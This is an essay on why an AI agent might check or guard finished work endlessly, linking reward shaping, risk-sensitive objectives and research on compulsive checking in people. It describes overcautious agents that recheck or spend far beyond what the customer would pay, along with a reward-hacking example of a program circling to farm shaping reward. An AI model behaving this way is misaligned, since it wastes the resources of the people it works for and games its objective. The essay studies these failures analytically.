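The agent can gain from checking even if its doubt doesn't return. If it checks a new batch that it can't repair, it has a 91 per cent chance of good news, which brings relief worth 8.9 per cent of the batch's value, and bad news carries no penalty. The check therefore brings relief worth 81 pence on average, even though it can't improve any of the clips.

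Something similar happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a particular place by rewarding progress towards it. FF (2021) explains in *Reward Shaping* that riding away carried no penalty, so the program learned to ride in circles and collect the reward for approaching the goal on every lap.

### Relief and doubt in balance

The remedy is to charge the agent for riding away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

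F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor γ is the agent's discount on the future, with 1 meaning no discount. This method, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. To apply it to dread, the designer can set Φ to −λ × q, treating the agent's risk estimate q as part of its situation. With no discount, the agent gains λ times any fall in q and loses λ times any rise.

Two rounds of checking and returning doubt show the difference on a £10 batch, with λ = 1:

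| Event | Change in risk | Reward for relief only | Relief and doubt in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean check | 1.1% to 0.11% | +9.9p | +9.9p |
| Doubt returns | 0.11% to 1.1% | 0 | −9.9p |
| Clean check | 1.1% to 0.11% | +9.9p | +9.9p |
| Doubt returns | 0.11% to 1.1% | 0 | −9.9p |
| Total after paying 4p for the checks | | +15.8p | −4p |

For a task that finishes, the guarantee also requires the dread potential to fall to zero when the agent stops. A new batch starts with dread worth £1, which is 10 per cent of £10. Two clean checks relieve 98.9 pence of this, and stopping relieves the last 1.1 pence. If the agent stops without checking, it gets the whole £1 of relief at once. The total is the same either way, so dread gives the agent no reason to prefer either option, and the agent makes the same two checks as one without dread.

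If the designer lets the remaining dread persist after the agent stops, the total relief depends on how low the final risk is. The formula then has the same effect as weighting failure more heavily. With λ = 99, the agent again makes four checks.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, this is the only kind of added reward that is certain to leave the best policies unchanged. Other formulas may be harmless in particular tasks, but a designer has to check whether they are. Ng and colleagues traced several known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

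Balanced dread doesn't change the agent's goal or its best policy, but it can help the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect on learning as giving the agent different starting estimates of how good its actions are. Dread of this kind is like an early hunch that risky situations are bad, which experience can correct.

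### Attending to the worst cases

An agent might instead judge a plan by its worst outcomes. One measure of this kind, which came from finance, is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases:

CVaR = average of Z, given that Z is among the worst α of outcomes

Z is whatever the agent cares about, such as the value of the batch. At α = 1 the agent averages over all outcomes. At α = 0.1 it averages over only the worst tenth, and as α approaches zero it considers only the worst outcome.

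If 1 per cent of batches are faulty, 10 in every 1,000 are bad. The worst tenth is 100 batches and includes all ten. An agent with α = 0.1 therefore behaves as if the risk were 10 per cent. For a batch worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is faulty, the measure works out as

CVaR = 1 − q/α, or 0 if q is greater than α

This is like multiplying the weight on failure by 1/α. With α = 0.1 the agent makes three checks, and with α = 0.01 it makes four if it plans ahead.

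The minimum of zero can make an agent give up on checking. At α = 0.01, a new batch with a 10 per cent risk looks certain to fail. If the agent makes one check and repairs what it finds, 1 per cent of batches are still faulty. These fill the worst 1 per cent, so the plan still looks certain to fail. An agent that considers only one check at a time will therefore see no benefit in making the first.

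CVaR can have much larger effects when the agent applies it repeatedly. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares several ways of using it over a series of decisions. An agent can assess the worst cases once, at the start, and adjust its later choices to fit that assessment. With nested CVaR, it instead applies the measure again at every stage to its own already pessimistic view of later stages. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step towards a reward. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR raises this to 50 per cent. Two steps from the reward, the traveller values it at a quarter of its full worth, although the true chance of reaching it is about 90 per cent.

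Suppose rust has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of ruining a batch of finished paperclips. Over 100 days the true risk is about 10 per cent. An agent that uses nested CVaR with α = 0.1 treats the daily risk as 1 per cent and the total as about 63 per cent, so it would pay much more for a dry cupboard or spare wire than the customer would.

An agent can be too cautious even when the odds are in its favour. Gagne and Dayan consider a series of stages, each with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1. Four stages are worth an average of 3.2 points. At α = 0.1, the nested measure treats each stage as a certain loss, so the total is −4 and each added stage lowers it further. The two researchers suggest that encouraging people to consider the whole series at once might make them less cautious, but leave testing this to future research.

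Pessimism about one's own future choices can have a similar effect. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which an agent values the next situation as a mixture of the best and worst actions it might take there:

value = (1 − β) × (value of the best action) + β × (value of the worst action)

An ordinary learning agent, with β = 0, has little reason to fear a distant danger that it can easily avoid later. An agent with β = 0.9 that could avoid the danger at every step still feels about 35 per cent of the full fear ten steps away, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A paperclip agent that doesn't trust itself to notice a bad clip tomorrow has a stronger reason to check today.

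It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent is cautious because it is risk-averse or because it overestimates the danger. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* used nested CVaR to model mice exploring an unfamiliar object. Lower values of α, which represent greater risk aversion, produced shorter and more cautious visits, but so did an exaggerated initial belief about danger. The data couldn't separate the two explanations. Someone watching a paperclip agent count its paperclips for the fourth time would have the same difficulty, and which explanation was correct would determine whether more evidence could reassure the agent.

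### Worry as planning

Gagne and Dayan have also used CVaR to explain why people worry. They introduced the idea in a conference paper, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020), and developed it in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022). They treat worry as optimal offline planning, which is planning that an agent does between actions. Mahajan and Seymour explain that the model uses prioritised replay, in which an agent mentally goes over possible events in order of how useful it would be to reconsider them. With CVaR as the objective, bad outcomes have an exaggerated effect on the agent's decisions. Thinking about them therefore becomes more useful by the agent's own standards, so it spends its spare time on possible disasters.

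Byrnes's anxious parent can't think about anything else, while the worrier in Gagne and Dayan's model plans efficiently for an objective that overemphasises disaster. If worry is planning, it should fade once the agent has a good plan that further thought wouldn't improve. In Byrnes's account, forced attention could continue after that, for as long as the anxiety lasts. Many human worries return to a question the person has already settled, which seems easier to explain with forced attention. But an agent that keeps revising its estimates could also have a reason to start planning again.

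Some of the evidence that people use something like CVaR comes from a standard laboratory task in which they make two choices in a row to find a reward. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, found that a strongly risk-averse version of the measure fitted many participants' choices. If researchers leave risk out of their model, this caution can look like stubborn repetition or slow learning. These findings are at best indirect evidence about worry, since the study did not record what participants thought about between choices.

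### Failing to drop a goal

An agent may also keep guarding against failure because it doesn't switch fully to its next goal. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can stop avoiding a punishment when it no longer counts. They analysed data from 192 online participants, after excluding 56 for poor performance.

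On each of 160 trials, participants chose between two actions. Either action could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, and the probabilities drifted during the experiment. On some trials participants were told to seek reward, so a gold circle earned them a point and a black one did nothing. On the others they were told to avoid punishment, so a black circle lost them a point and a gold one did nothing. The screen showed the circles' current values while participants decided, so they didn't have to remember the goal. They also saw what the action they hadn't chosen would have produced, so they didn't have to try it just to gain information.

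Black circles were harmless when the goal was reward, so a participant following the instructions perfectly would have ignored them. Many participants still tended to avoid an action after seeing it produce a black circle, which Sharp and colleagues call goal perseveration. In their computational model, participants relied on goal perseveration more when avoiding punishment than when seeking reward (p = 0.026, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference). They relied more on the flexible strategy of following the current goal when seeking reward.

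Participants also followed the reward goal more closely in the half of the experiment where it came up more often, but they showed no significant adjustment for the punishment goal.

The researchers suggest that perseveration may be a sensible way to save effort, because always avoiding black circles is easier than keeping track of a changing goal. In simulations, an agent that always avoided punishment but otherwise followed the reward goal flexibly lost no more points to punishment than a fully flexible agent. It did earn fewer rewards. A paperclip agent with this habit might keep protecting a finished batch when it was supposed to be making staples, and so make fewer staples. It could do this without an exaggerated fear of bad clips.

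The link with anxiety is much weaker. In the simplest comparison, people who worried more did not show significantly more perseveration in avoiding punishment (p = 0.16). The relationship became stronger after the researchers controlled for obsessive-compulsive symptoms, physical anxiety and participants' other strategies (p = 0.04), but it was no longer significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08). Sharp and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They found no corresponding link with obsessive-compulsive symptoms or physical anxiety, though few participants had much physical anxiety, which made a link with it harder to detect.

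Three years later, *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) still described the effect of anxiety on planning as something that clinicians had suggested but not shown. In a further experiment, described in Sharp Lab's *worry as planning*, participants learned a map of images by moving from one to another. Those who worried a lot planned around bad outcomes even where doing so could only harm them. The lab tentatively suggests that chronic worriers have poor control over when to start planning. An agent with that problem could estimate the risk reasonably and still plan for it when it didn't need to.

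## Compulsive checking in people

The best-known human case of endless checking is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have obsessions, compulsions or both, as Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues (2025) explain in a review, *Memory Functions in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*. An obsession is an unwanted thought, urge or image that keeps coming back and causes distress. A compulsion is an act the person feels driven to repeat, often to relieve anxiety or prevent a feared event, even though the act is clearly excessive or couldn't realistically prevent that event.

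Checking is the most common compulsion. In *What Checkers Actually Check*, Harkin, Miellet and Kessler (2012) estimate that 50 to 80 per cent of patients check compulsively and that about 15 per cent of the general population has a milder tendency to check. Someone who checks compulsively may turn off the stove, watch the knob reach zero, and still go back five times to check it before leaving the house. Psychologists disagree about why people keep checking after they have seen that the stove is off.

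### Responsibility, probability and seriousness

Rachman (2002), in *A cognitive theory of compulsive checking*, argued that people check compulsively when they believe they have a special responsibility for preventing harm, mainly to others, and are unsure whether they have removed the threat. Three "multipliers" determine how intensely and how long they check. As the name suggests, one can write them as a product:

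urge to check = responsibility × probability of harm × seriousness of harm

If any of the three factors is zero, so is the urge to check. A hotel guest may feel no need to check the kitchen ovens, because they are someone else's responsibility. For the paperclip agent, the probability is its residual risk, and the other two factors together make up the weight it puts on failure.

The multipliers alone can't explain checking that never ends. A person who felt a hundred times too responsible for a stove would still stop checking it fairly soon if each look removed most of the doubt, just as the paperclip agent that gave failure a hundred times its proper weight would.

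Rachman argues that people keep checking because checking makes them feel more responsible, makes harm seem more probable and lowers their confidence in their memory. The threat also has no certain end, since a stove that is off now could start a fire tomorrow.

How strong these effects must be depends on how much a check reassures. Suppose a look at the stove removes half of a person's doubt but leaves them feeling twice as responsible. The urge to check then stays as strong as before, however often they look. If a look removed nine tenths of the doubt, responsibility would have to rise tenfold each time to keep the urge as strong, which is hard to believe. Rachman's mechanism therefore works best when checks are already rather unconvincing.

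Experiments support part of the theory. In *To check or not to check*, a University of British Columbia thesis, Haring set out to provide the first experimental tests, using undergraduates among others. The National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, describes an experiment in which people checked more when harm was more probable or more serious. The effect was strongest in people with OCD who check compulsively. Responsibility had no overall effect, but the researchers were less successful than they had expected at making participants feel responsible.

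*Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* (2019), a review by Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues, contains some other evidence for the role of responsibility. In one of the experiments it covers, 28 patients with OCD were less confident in their memory than 28 healthy people when their responsibility was high. In another, high responsibility lowered the confidence of 11 patients. Both studies were small and measured confidence rather than the number of checks.

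### The missing feeling of completion

Henry Szechtman and Erik Woody proposed a different explanation in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation* (2004). In their view, people normally stop taking a precaution when they get a "feeling of knowing" that the task is complete. They call this feeling yedasentience and compare it to the fullness that ends a meal. People with OCD keep going because the feeling doesn't arrive, or is too weak to stop them.

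Woody and Szechtman (2011) describe the feeling as part of a motivation system that evolved to deal with potential threats. A person can't learn by trial and error how careful to be with rare disasters, because even one house fire may be too many. *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, another paper on the theory, explains why such a system needs an internal signal to end it. Nobody can be logically certain that a potential threat is absent, so nothing in the surroundings can show that it is time to stop. Compulsive hand washers can see that their hands look clean but can't produce the normal conviction that they are.

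People, like an agent that maximises its probability of success, can always check again to become slightly more certain. Most people stop when they feel that they have checked enough. According to Szechtman and Woody, this feeling no longer stops people with OCD, so they may check endlessly even if their fear is not exaggerated.

Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2012), in *When Too Much Is Not Enough*, tested whether the fault in compulsive washing lies in starting or stopping. They compared 57 patients who washed compulsively with 57 people who had no known mental disorder. Each participant moved a hand around for two minutes in a bin of wet nappies, dry nappies or polystyrene beads. The nappies were clean, but they came in a hospital bin labelled "Pediatrics". Afterwards participants washed for up to 30 seconds, rested, then washed again for as long as they wanted.

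The researchers measured alarm through the heartbeat, which normally speeds up and slows down with breathing and becomes more regular when a person senses a possible threat. The nappies alarmed patients and the comparison group about equally. The 30-second wash calmed the patients significantly less than it calmed the comparison group. After the unlimited wash, the two groups no longer differed significantly in alarm, but the patients had washed for much longer and were still less satisfied. This suggests that the patients' stopping signal is weak rather than absent.

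Hinds and colleagues then gave the task to 13 patients who checked compulsively, and washing calmed them about as much as it calmed healthy people. The researchers concluded that each patient's stopping problem is specific to their own symptoms. That is plausible, but 13 patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the experiment didn't involve any checking. The direct evidence for a weak stopping signal therefore comes from compulsive washers, not from the checkers Rachman's theory describes.

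Before this experiment, Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz had criticised the theory in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?* They argued that Szechtman and Woody had used evidence selectively, left many features of OCD unexplained, and failed to distinguish it from generalised anxiety disorder, which involves excessive worry about many things. They also considered some of the theory's predictions unfalsifiable and others already refuted. In their reply, Woody and Szechtman (2005) defended the distinction between starting and stopping. The nappy experiment later showed that at least this part of the theory makes a testable prediction.

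If Szechtman and Woody are right, compulsive checkers differ from an agent that is rewarded for relief and checks because every check brings it. The washers kept washing because relief came slowly.

### How repeated checking weakens trust in memory

Rachman's claim that checking lowers confidence in memory has much more experimental support. Van den Hout and Kindt tested it in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003) with a computer animation of a gas stove. Healthy volunteers, 39 in one experiment and 40 in another, used a mouse to turn on three of the six gas rings, turn them off and check them. They then had to name the three rings and rate how confident they were in their answer and how vivid and detailed their memory was.

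Half of the volunteers kept repeating the procedure with different sets of rings. The others did the same with virtual light bulbs. After twenty rounds, everyone took the stove test again.

Both groups still remembered the rings accurately. But the volunteers who had kept checking the stove were much less confident in their memories, which were also much less vivid and detailed. The light-bulb group had checked just as much without any such drop, so tiredness and boredom are unlikely explanations.

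Van den Hout and Kindt suggest that repeated checking makes the stove familiar, and that people notice fewer sights and sounds when they handle familiar things. People then remember the check in less detail, so they distrust the memory. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2015) tested parts of this explanation in *Automatization and familiarity in repeated checking*, with mixed results. Checking did become automatic with practice. When the researchers made the task moderately less familiar, checking became less automatic, but participants still lost confidence in their memory. When they made it much less familiar, participants lost less confidence, though their checking was still automatic. Familiarity seems to contribute to the loss of confidence, but the evidence that automatic checking causes it is weaker.

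The effect also occurs with real appliances. In *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (2006), Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault had 50 undergraduates repeatedly operate and check either a kitchen stove or a sink. Those who repeatedly checked the stove lost confidence in their memory of it, and the memory became less vivid and detailed.

*OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 studies with about 1,600 participants, most of them healthy. Repeated checking reduced memory confidence, vividness and detail by almost 0.9 standard deviations each, compared with checking something irrelevant. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large.

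Memory also became slightly less accurate, by about a third of a standard deviation across the 17 studies that allowed the comparison, although few of them had found a drop individually. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified, but Van den Hout and colleagues doubt that such a small drop in accuracy caused the much larger drop in confidence.

They also ran an improved experiment with 88 students, in which the computer recorded what each student checked. Confidence again fell only after relevant checking. About 85 per cent of students correctly recalled which rings or bulbs the instructions had named, but fewer than half had checked exactly those. Earlier experiments compared people's answers only with the instructions, so they may have overestimated how well people remembered what they had checked. The researchers suspect that students were careless because their mistakes had no consequences,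 unlike mistakes with a real stove.

*The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach, 2024) reports a more recent experiment on body checking, a common symptom of eating disorders. Each of 77 women without an eating disorder examined six parts of her body in a mirror, named the part she had checked last and rated how certain she was. Then 39 women made 48 more checks of the same body parts, while the other 38 made 48 checks of a toy lorry. When they all repeated the original test, certainty had fallen only in the body-checking group. About 95 per cent of answers were correct overall, and recall didn't change significantly in either group.

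These experiments show less about everyday doubt than they may seem to. A person can be unsure which three rings they checked and still be certain that all six are off. The women in the mirror experiment became less certain which body part they had checked last, which is different from being less certain of their waist size.

The researchers also told participants when to check, so the experiments don't show that lower confidence makes people want to check more. As evidence that it does, Harkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Alcolado and Radomsky gave healthy people false feedback about their memory. Those who heard that their memory was poor had stronger urges to check than those who heard that it was good. Lower confidence can therefore in turn increase at least the urge to check.

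The distrust may be specific to the kind of check. In another experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, people checked a stove either by hand or in their imagination. Repeating one kind of check damaged their memory of that kind only. Other researchers found that staring at something for a long time makes people distrust their eyes rather than their memory. A compulsive checker might therefore move from one method to another and lose trust in each in turn. The paperclip agent also changed methods when it suspected a blind spot, but its old counts remained as reliable as before.

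Low confidence in memory and other abilities is common in OCD, but some patients evidently check without it. Gurrieri and colleagues conclude that patients with checking symptoms usually perform normally on memory tests but have little confidence in the results. Hoven and colleagues list 23 studies of patients, covering memory and other abilities. Sixteen found lower confidence in at least some conditions, and seven found no difference from the comparison group.

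### Does anxiety drive the checking?

If anxiety caused compulsive checking, more anxious people should check more. Biria, Banca and colleagues (2023), in *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, found that more anxious patients did check more, but found no such link among healthy people. They showed 31 patients and 29 healthy volunteers 40 pairs of drawings, one drawing at a time, and asked whether the two were the same or differed by about 5 per cent in size or angle. Participants could look again as often as they liked, and nobody told them whether they were right.

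On average, the patients looked again 48 times and the volunteers 26 times. The patients were less confident than the volunteers, although 82 per cent of their answers were correct, compared with 80 per cent of the volunteers' answers.

Patients who were generally more anxious looked again more often (correlation 0.47). Those who doubted more in everyday life also checked more, but checking had no clear relationship with how poorly patients tolerated uncertainty. In the healthy volunteers, the correlation between anxiety and checking was −0.33, which was not statistically significant and gives no sign that anxiety makes healthy people check.

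The task may not measure the checking patients do in daily life, such as going back to check the kitchen. Patients with more severe compulsions didn't recheck more often, and the seven whose main symptom was checking behaved much like the rest. Biria and colleagues reply that no single laboratory task is likely to capture everyone's rituals.

The researchers also call the patients' checking dysfunctional because it wasn't significantly correlated with accuracy (0.29), whereas healthy people who checked more were more accurate (0.50). With about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The researchers themselves observe that the patients who checked most were the most accurate, so the extra checking wasn't necessarily useless, though it may well have been over-insurance.

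Excessive checking does not seem to require a threat either. Biria and colleagues saw it in a task with nothing to fear, and they cite an experiment in which patients checked more than healthy people when they could win a reward, rather than when something unpleasant could happen to them.

Baptista, Maheu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*, asked 28 healthy people to judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Participants could check by replaying the dots before answering, and they sensibly did so more when the direction was harder to see. Those who reported more obsessive-compulsive symptoms matched their checking more closely to the difficulty, while those who distrusted their own memory and thinking matched it less closely, even though people with more symptoms also tended to have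 more of this distrust.

Mild symptoms may make people check carefully, and checking may become indiscriminate when people stop trusting their own judgement, but the sample is too small to settle this. Participants were also less accurate after replays of equally difficult clouds, perhaps because the dots were in different places each time. They may also have replayed clouds when their attention had wandered, in which case the inattention, rather than the replay, would explain the lower accuracy.

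Anxiety and compulsiveness may affect confidence in opposite ways. In two samples of almost 500 people each, included in Hoven and colleagues' review, Rouault and colleagues found no relationship between OCD symptoms and confidence. But when they grouped symptoms from several disorders, people high in anxiety and depression were less confident and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, while people high in compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident and worse at this. So anxiety might make someone check because they feel unsure, while compulsiveness might make them check at the wrong times.

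### Treatment by not checking

The standard psychological treatment for compulsive checking is exposure with response prevention. The patient deliberately does something that provokes the urge to check and then doesn't check. With a therapist's help, a patient might boil a kettle on the stove, turn the ring off, leave the house without looking back and wait while the discomfort rises and fades. Patients begin with situations that cause moderate distress and work up to harder ones, such as leaving for a whole weekend. They also have to avoid substitutes for checking, such as asking a partner whether the stove is off or mentally replaying turning it off.

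Salkovskis (1999), in *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder*, says that a series of experiments by Rachman and colleagues in the mid-1970s was crucial to developing therapy in which patients resist the urge to check. The treatment relies on the urge usually fading by itself if the patient waits long enough. Patients who always check never find this out, because checking relieves their discomfort first. That relief also reinforces the habit, which should weaken without it.

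Patients may also learn that the disaster they expect doesn't happen, but this explanation fits washing better than checking. Someone who always washes can believe that only the soap kept them healthy, whereas someone who goes back to the stove and finds it off should learn that they had already turned it off. If they don't, their problem can't only be a lack of evidence.

The memory experiments suggest that checking less might also help patients regain confidence in their memory, because one deliberate look leaves a clearer memory than the twentieth. Jarrett (2006), reporting the stove experiment for the British Psychological Society in *How anxious checking makes us doubt our memory*, quoted the suggestion that explaining this effect to patients would help motivate them to check less. Ben Zaken Linn and colleagues recommend the same for people who compulsively check their bodies.

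Salkovskis adds a cognitive explanation. Most people occasionally think they might have left the gas on. He argues that this thought becomes an obsession when someone takes it to mean they could be responsible for harm, through what they do or fail to do. Cognitive behaviour therapy therefore tries to change the interpretation as well as the checking.

Exposure with response prevention helps many patients considerably, but many still have some symptoms afterwards, and others refuse the treatment or give up because it is so unpleasant. Its benefits would be hard to explain if compulsive checkers were simply responding to a danger they had judged correctly.

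### People compared with an ideal reasoner

People may become less certain about their checks as they repeat them. By contrast, a paperclip agent with a perfect record of its counts becomes less doubtful each time a count finds no error, and its doubt rises again only if it gets new evidence of a problem or something happens to the clips.

Memory distrust could make even an ideal reasoner check more. Suppose the agent has counted the clips once and found no fault, but it has no written record and relies on its memory of the count. It believes with probability m that the memory is real. Otherwise it assumes that it would have had the same memory whatever the state of the clips, so the memory tells it nothing. Bayes's rule then gives

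residual risk = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9m) / (1 − 0.09m)

| Trust in the memory (m) | Residual risk | Value of another check on a £10 batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 10p |
| 90% | 2.1% | 19p |
| 50% | 5.8% | 52p |
| 0% | 10% | 90p |

An agent that only half trusts its memory has five times as much reason to check again as one that trusts it completely. If checking lowered that trust further, each check would make the next one more valuable. This could happen even if the agent felt no dread and made no mistake in its reasoning.

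The loop ends if the agent can combine its memories. If it had twenty memories of clean counts, each with an independent 50% chance of being real, the chance that all of them were false would be less than one in a million. Participants in the stove experiments couldn't combine their memories this way, because they turned rings on again in every round and only the latest check mattered. A finished batch of paperclips doesn't change between counts, so the earlier counts still matter.

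Someone who returns to the same stove five times in ten minutes is more like the paperclip agent, because nobody has touched the knobs in between. Five hazy memories of checking the stove should be fairly convincing together. If they aren't, the person may be unable to tell the memories apart, or may lack the feeling of completion that Szechtman and Woody describe. A photograph of the knobs could help distinguish these explanations. It should reassure someone who only distrusts their memory, but it might not help someone who can see that the stove is off and still doesn't feel that it is.

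People with OCD also differ from a maximiser in how they judge their own behaviour. Hinds and colleagues point out that patients typically find their compulsions excessive and unwarranted. Checking conflicts with other things patients want, such as getting to work on time. A therapist can appeal to these other wants, which a pure maximiser would lack.

### Which machines could have the same flaw?

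An agent built on a language model might develop something like memory distrust, though a program that logs every count and updates its estimate by Bayes's rule wouldn't. The agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it may have to replace its older notes with a summary. A note that all 32 clips passed at 10.15, after the last repair, might shrink to "checked the batch". The agent then can't tell whether it checked before or after the repair, so it has a reason to check again. Each check produces more notes to summarise, so checking could itself cause the loss of detail, much as van den Hout and Kindt believe it does in people.

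The same thing could happen to an agent that keeps all its records but trusts the more detailed ones more. This rule is often sensible, because careful inspections usually produce fuller reports. But if the agent writes shorter reports as a check becomes routine, it will trust its twentieth inspection less than its first, even if both were equally thorough.

An agent could also lack an effective stopping signal. Its designers might train a separate network to recognise when a task is complete, and have the agent continue until that network classes the task as done. If none of the training examples looked like a tray of 32 paperclips, the network might never recognise one as finished. The agent could then calculate the risk correctly and still be unable to stop, rather like a hand washer who can see that their hands are clean. The fear model in the Atari programs might fail in a similar way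 if designers used it to assess finished work. It predicts disaster from the situation it observes, so if a count that finds no error leaves that situation looking the same, the prediction stays the same too.

Rachman's rising sense of danger may also have a counterpart in agents. An agent that reads its own history might treat a long series of checks as evidence that the task is dangerous, since people usually check dangerous things more often. Checking would then make it more worried, even though every check found nothing wrong. An ideal reasoner would avoid this mistake by remembering that it made the checks because of its own earlier caution, not because of a new fault.

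Response prevention wouldn't calm all of these agents. It works in people partly because the urge to check fades while they wait. A penalty proportional to residual risk stays the same until the agent changes its estimate of that risk, so an agent prevented from recounting its paperclips would be just as worried after an hour. For an agent that summarises its notes, a permanent record of the last count would probably work better than waiting. The agent with the faulty completion network would need that network repaired.

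## Stockpiling resources and resisting interruption

A person worried about the stove can check the knobs or have the gas cut off at the meter. Checking shows whether the stove is already on or off. Cutting off the gas guards against what might happen later, even if the person never looks at the stove again. An agent anxious about failing could both check and take precautions. But precautions often use up things that other people want, and dread increases this burden in a different way than it increases the burden of checking.

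### Risks that return every day

If a batch of paperclips is undisturbed after two clean counts, a third count can remove only a tenth as much doubt as the second could. But if damp has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the clips with rust today, it has the same chance tomorrow, however well the agent guarded them today.

A heavy weight on failure therefore becomes much more expensive than it was in checking. Suppose the customer will collect a £10 batch in 100 days, and the agent can hire a dehumidifier that removes the whole risk for 50 pence a day. Each day's protection is worth 1 penny to the customer, who wouldn't hire the dehumidifier. An agent that counts failure a hundred times as heavily values each day's protection at £1, so it hires the dehumidifier and spends £50 protecting a £10 batch. The same agent wasted less than 3 pence when it was checking finished work.

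Buying a dry cupboard once would solve the problem, so spending is large only when the risk keeps returning and has no cheap cure. The collection date also limits the spending. An agent that always had to have 32 good clips would have no such date.

The agent also learns less from precautions than from checks. If the clips are still bright after 100 days, the dehumidifier may have saved them, but they had about a 90 per cent chance of surviving without it. An agent that always guards against a danger it overestimates never learns that the danger is smaller than it thinks. Precautions also become more valuable once the agent can't repair a fault, because it would have no second chance, whereas checks are then worth nothing.

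### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave the standard classification of precautions in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection, such as a burglar alarm, lowers the probability of a loss. Self-insurance lowers the size of a loss, as a safe does by limiting what a burglar can take.

An agent whose objective is either met or not can only make failure less likely. It can't make a failure smaller if 31 good clips are as bad as none. An insurance policy wouldn't help either, because the agent values money only as a means to clips. The economists Cook and Graham saw a related gap in Ehrlich and Becker's theory, which covered goods that the market values appropriately but not irreplaceable ones, and success is irreplaceable to a pure maximiser.

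Whether spare wire counts as self-insurance or self-protection depends on the loss being considered. It doesn't stop a clip from going bad, but it makes a bad clip easy to replace, so it is self-insurance against bad clips. For the order as a whole, it is self-protection, because it lowers the chance that the agent will deliver fewer than 32 clips.

*Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving* models people who can also save. In that model, a more risk-averse person always chooses more self-insurance, but chooses more self-protection only if the loss is improbable enough. The usual explanation is that someone who buys an alarm and is burgled anyway has also lost the price of the alarm, so buying one makes the worst outcome slightly worse. An agent that attends mainly to its worst cases might therefore protect itself too little against a likely failure and too much against an unlikely one.

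If the customer paid about 31 pence for each good clip instead of £10 for all 32, the agent could insure itself as well. One bad clip would then cost it 31 pence, so it would have much less reason to guard the last clip at great expense.

### What homeowners pay to avoid small losses

People over-insure too. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) measured this in American home insurance. Homeowners choose a deductible, the part of any claim they pay themselves. A lower deductible means a higher premium.

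An earlier version of Sydnor's study, from 2006, used a random sample of 50,000 policyholders at a large insurer, 83 per cent of whom had chosen a deductible below $1,000. The most common choice was $500, which typically added $100 a year to the premium. Fewer than 5 per cent of customers made a claim in a year, so the extra $500 of cover was worth about $25 a year on average. The typical homeowner gave up $75 a year to avoid a loss of at most $400, after subtracting the extra premium. They would have needed to make a claim every five years to break even.

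Economists usually explain insurance by risk aversion, which they derive from the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. But $400 makes little difference to most homeowners' wealth, and Sydnor found that their choices would require implausibly extreme risk aversion. In the earlier version of the paper, prospect theory could account for these choices. It assumes that people give small probabilities too much weight and care more about losses than about equal gains, and each tendency explained about half of the excess. In an artificial agent, these tendencies would correspond roughly to an inflated F and a large λ in the fear formula, although people may know the true odds and still give them too much weight.

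Schwarcz (2010), in *Insurance Demand Anomalies and Regulation*, argues that mistakes explain much of people's odd insurance purchases, but some may be a sensible way to manage anxiety. He imagines someone who worries constantly after an earthquake, even though they know another is no more likely than before. Insurance is now worth more to that person because it would also end the worry.

If Schwarcz is right, the homeowner's $75 isn't entirely wasted, because it buys peace of mind. The paperclip customer gets no such benefit when the agent's dread signal falls. So the same purchase could be reasonable for an anxious person insuring their own house but over-insurance for an agent acting for someone else.

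It is uncertain how far the result generalises. In *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?*, Kunreuther and Pauly found no strong bias of this kind in a controlled experiment on health cover, though people's choices were related to their desire for peace of mind. Pressure from salespeople may explain part of the difference. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the most common deductible in home insurance is now $1,000, which may partly reflect inflation. The median deductible is about 0.3 per cent of the amount the home is insured for, and the median expected loss is only 0.09 per cent a year.

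People also neglect much larger risks. Schwarcz reports that many owners in flood-prone areas don't buy federal flood insurance, although the government subsidises it heavily and the law often requires it. They seem to ignore risks they consider improbable enough, then buy cover after a flood draws their attention to the danger. Similarly, if an agent's dread signal responded only to risks the agent was thinking about, it might devote a lot of resources to preventing rust and none to making sure it hadn't misread an order.
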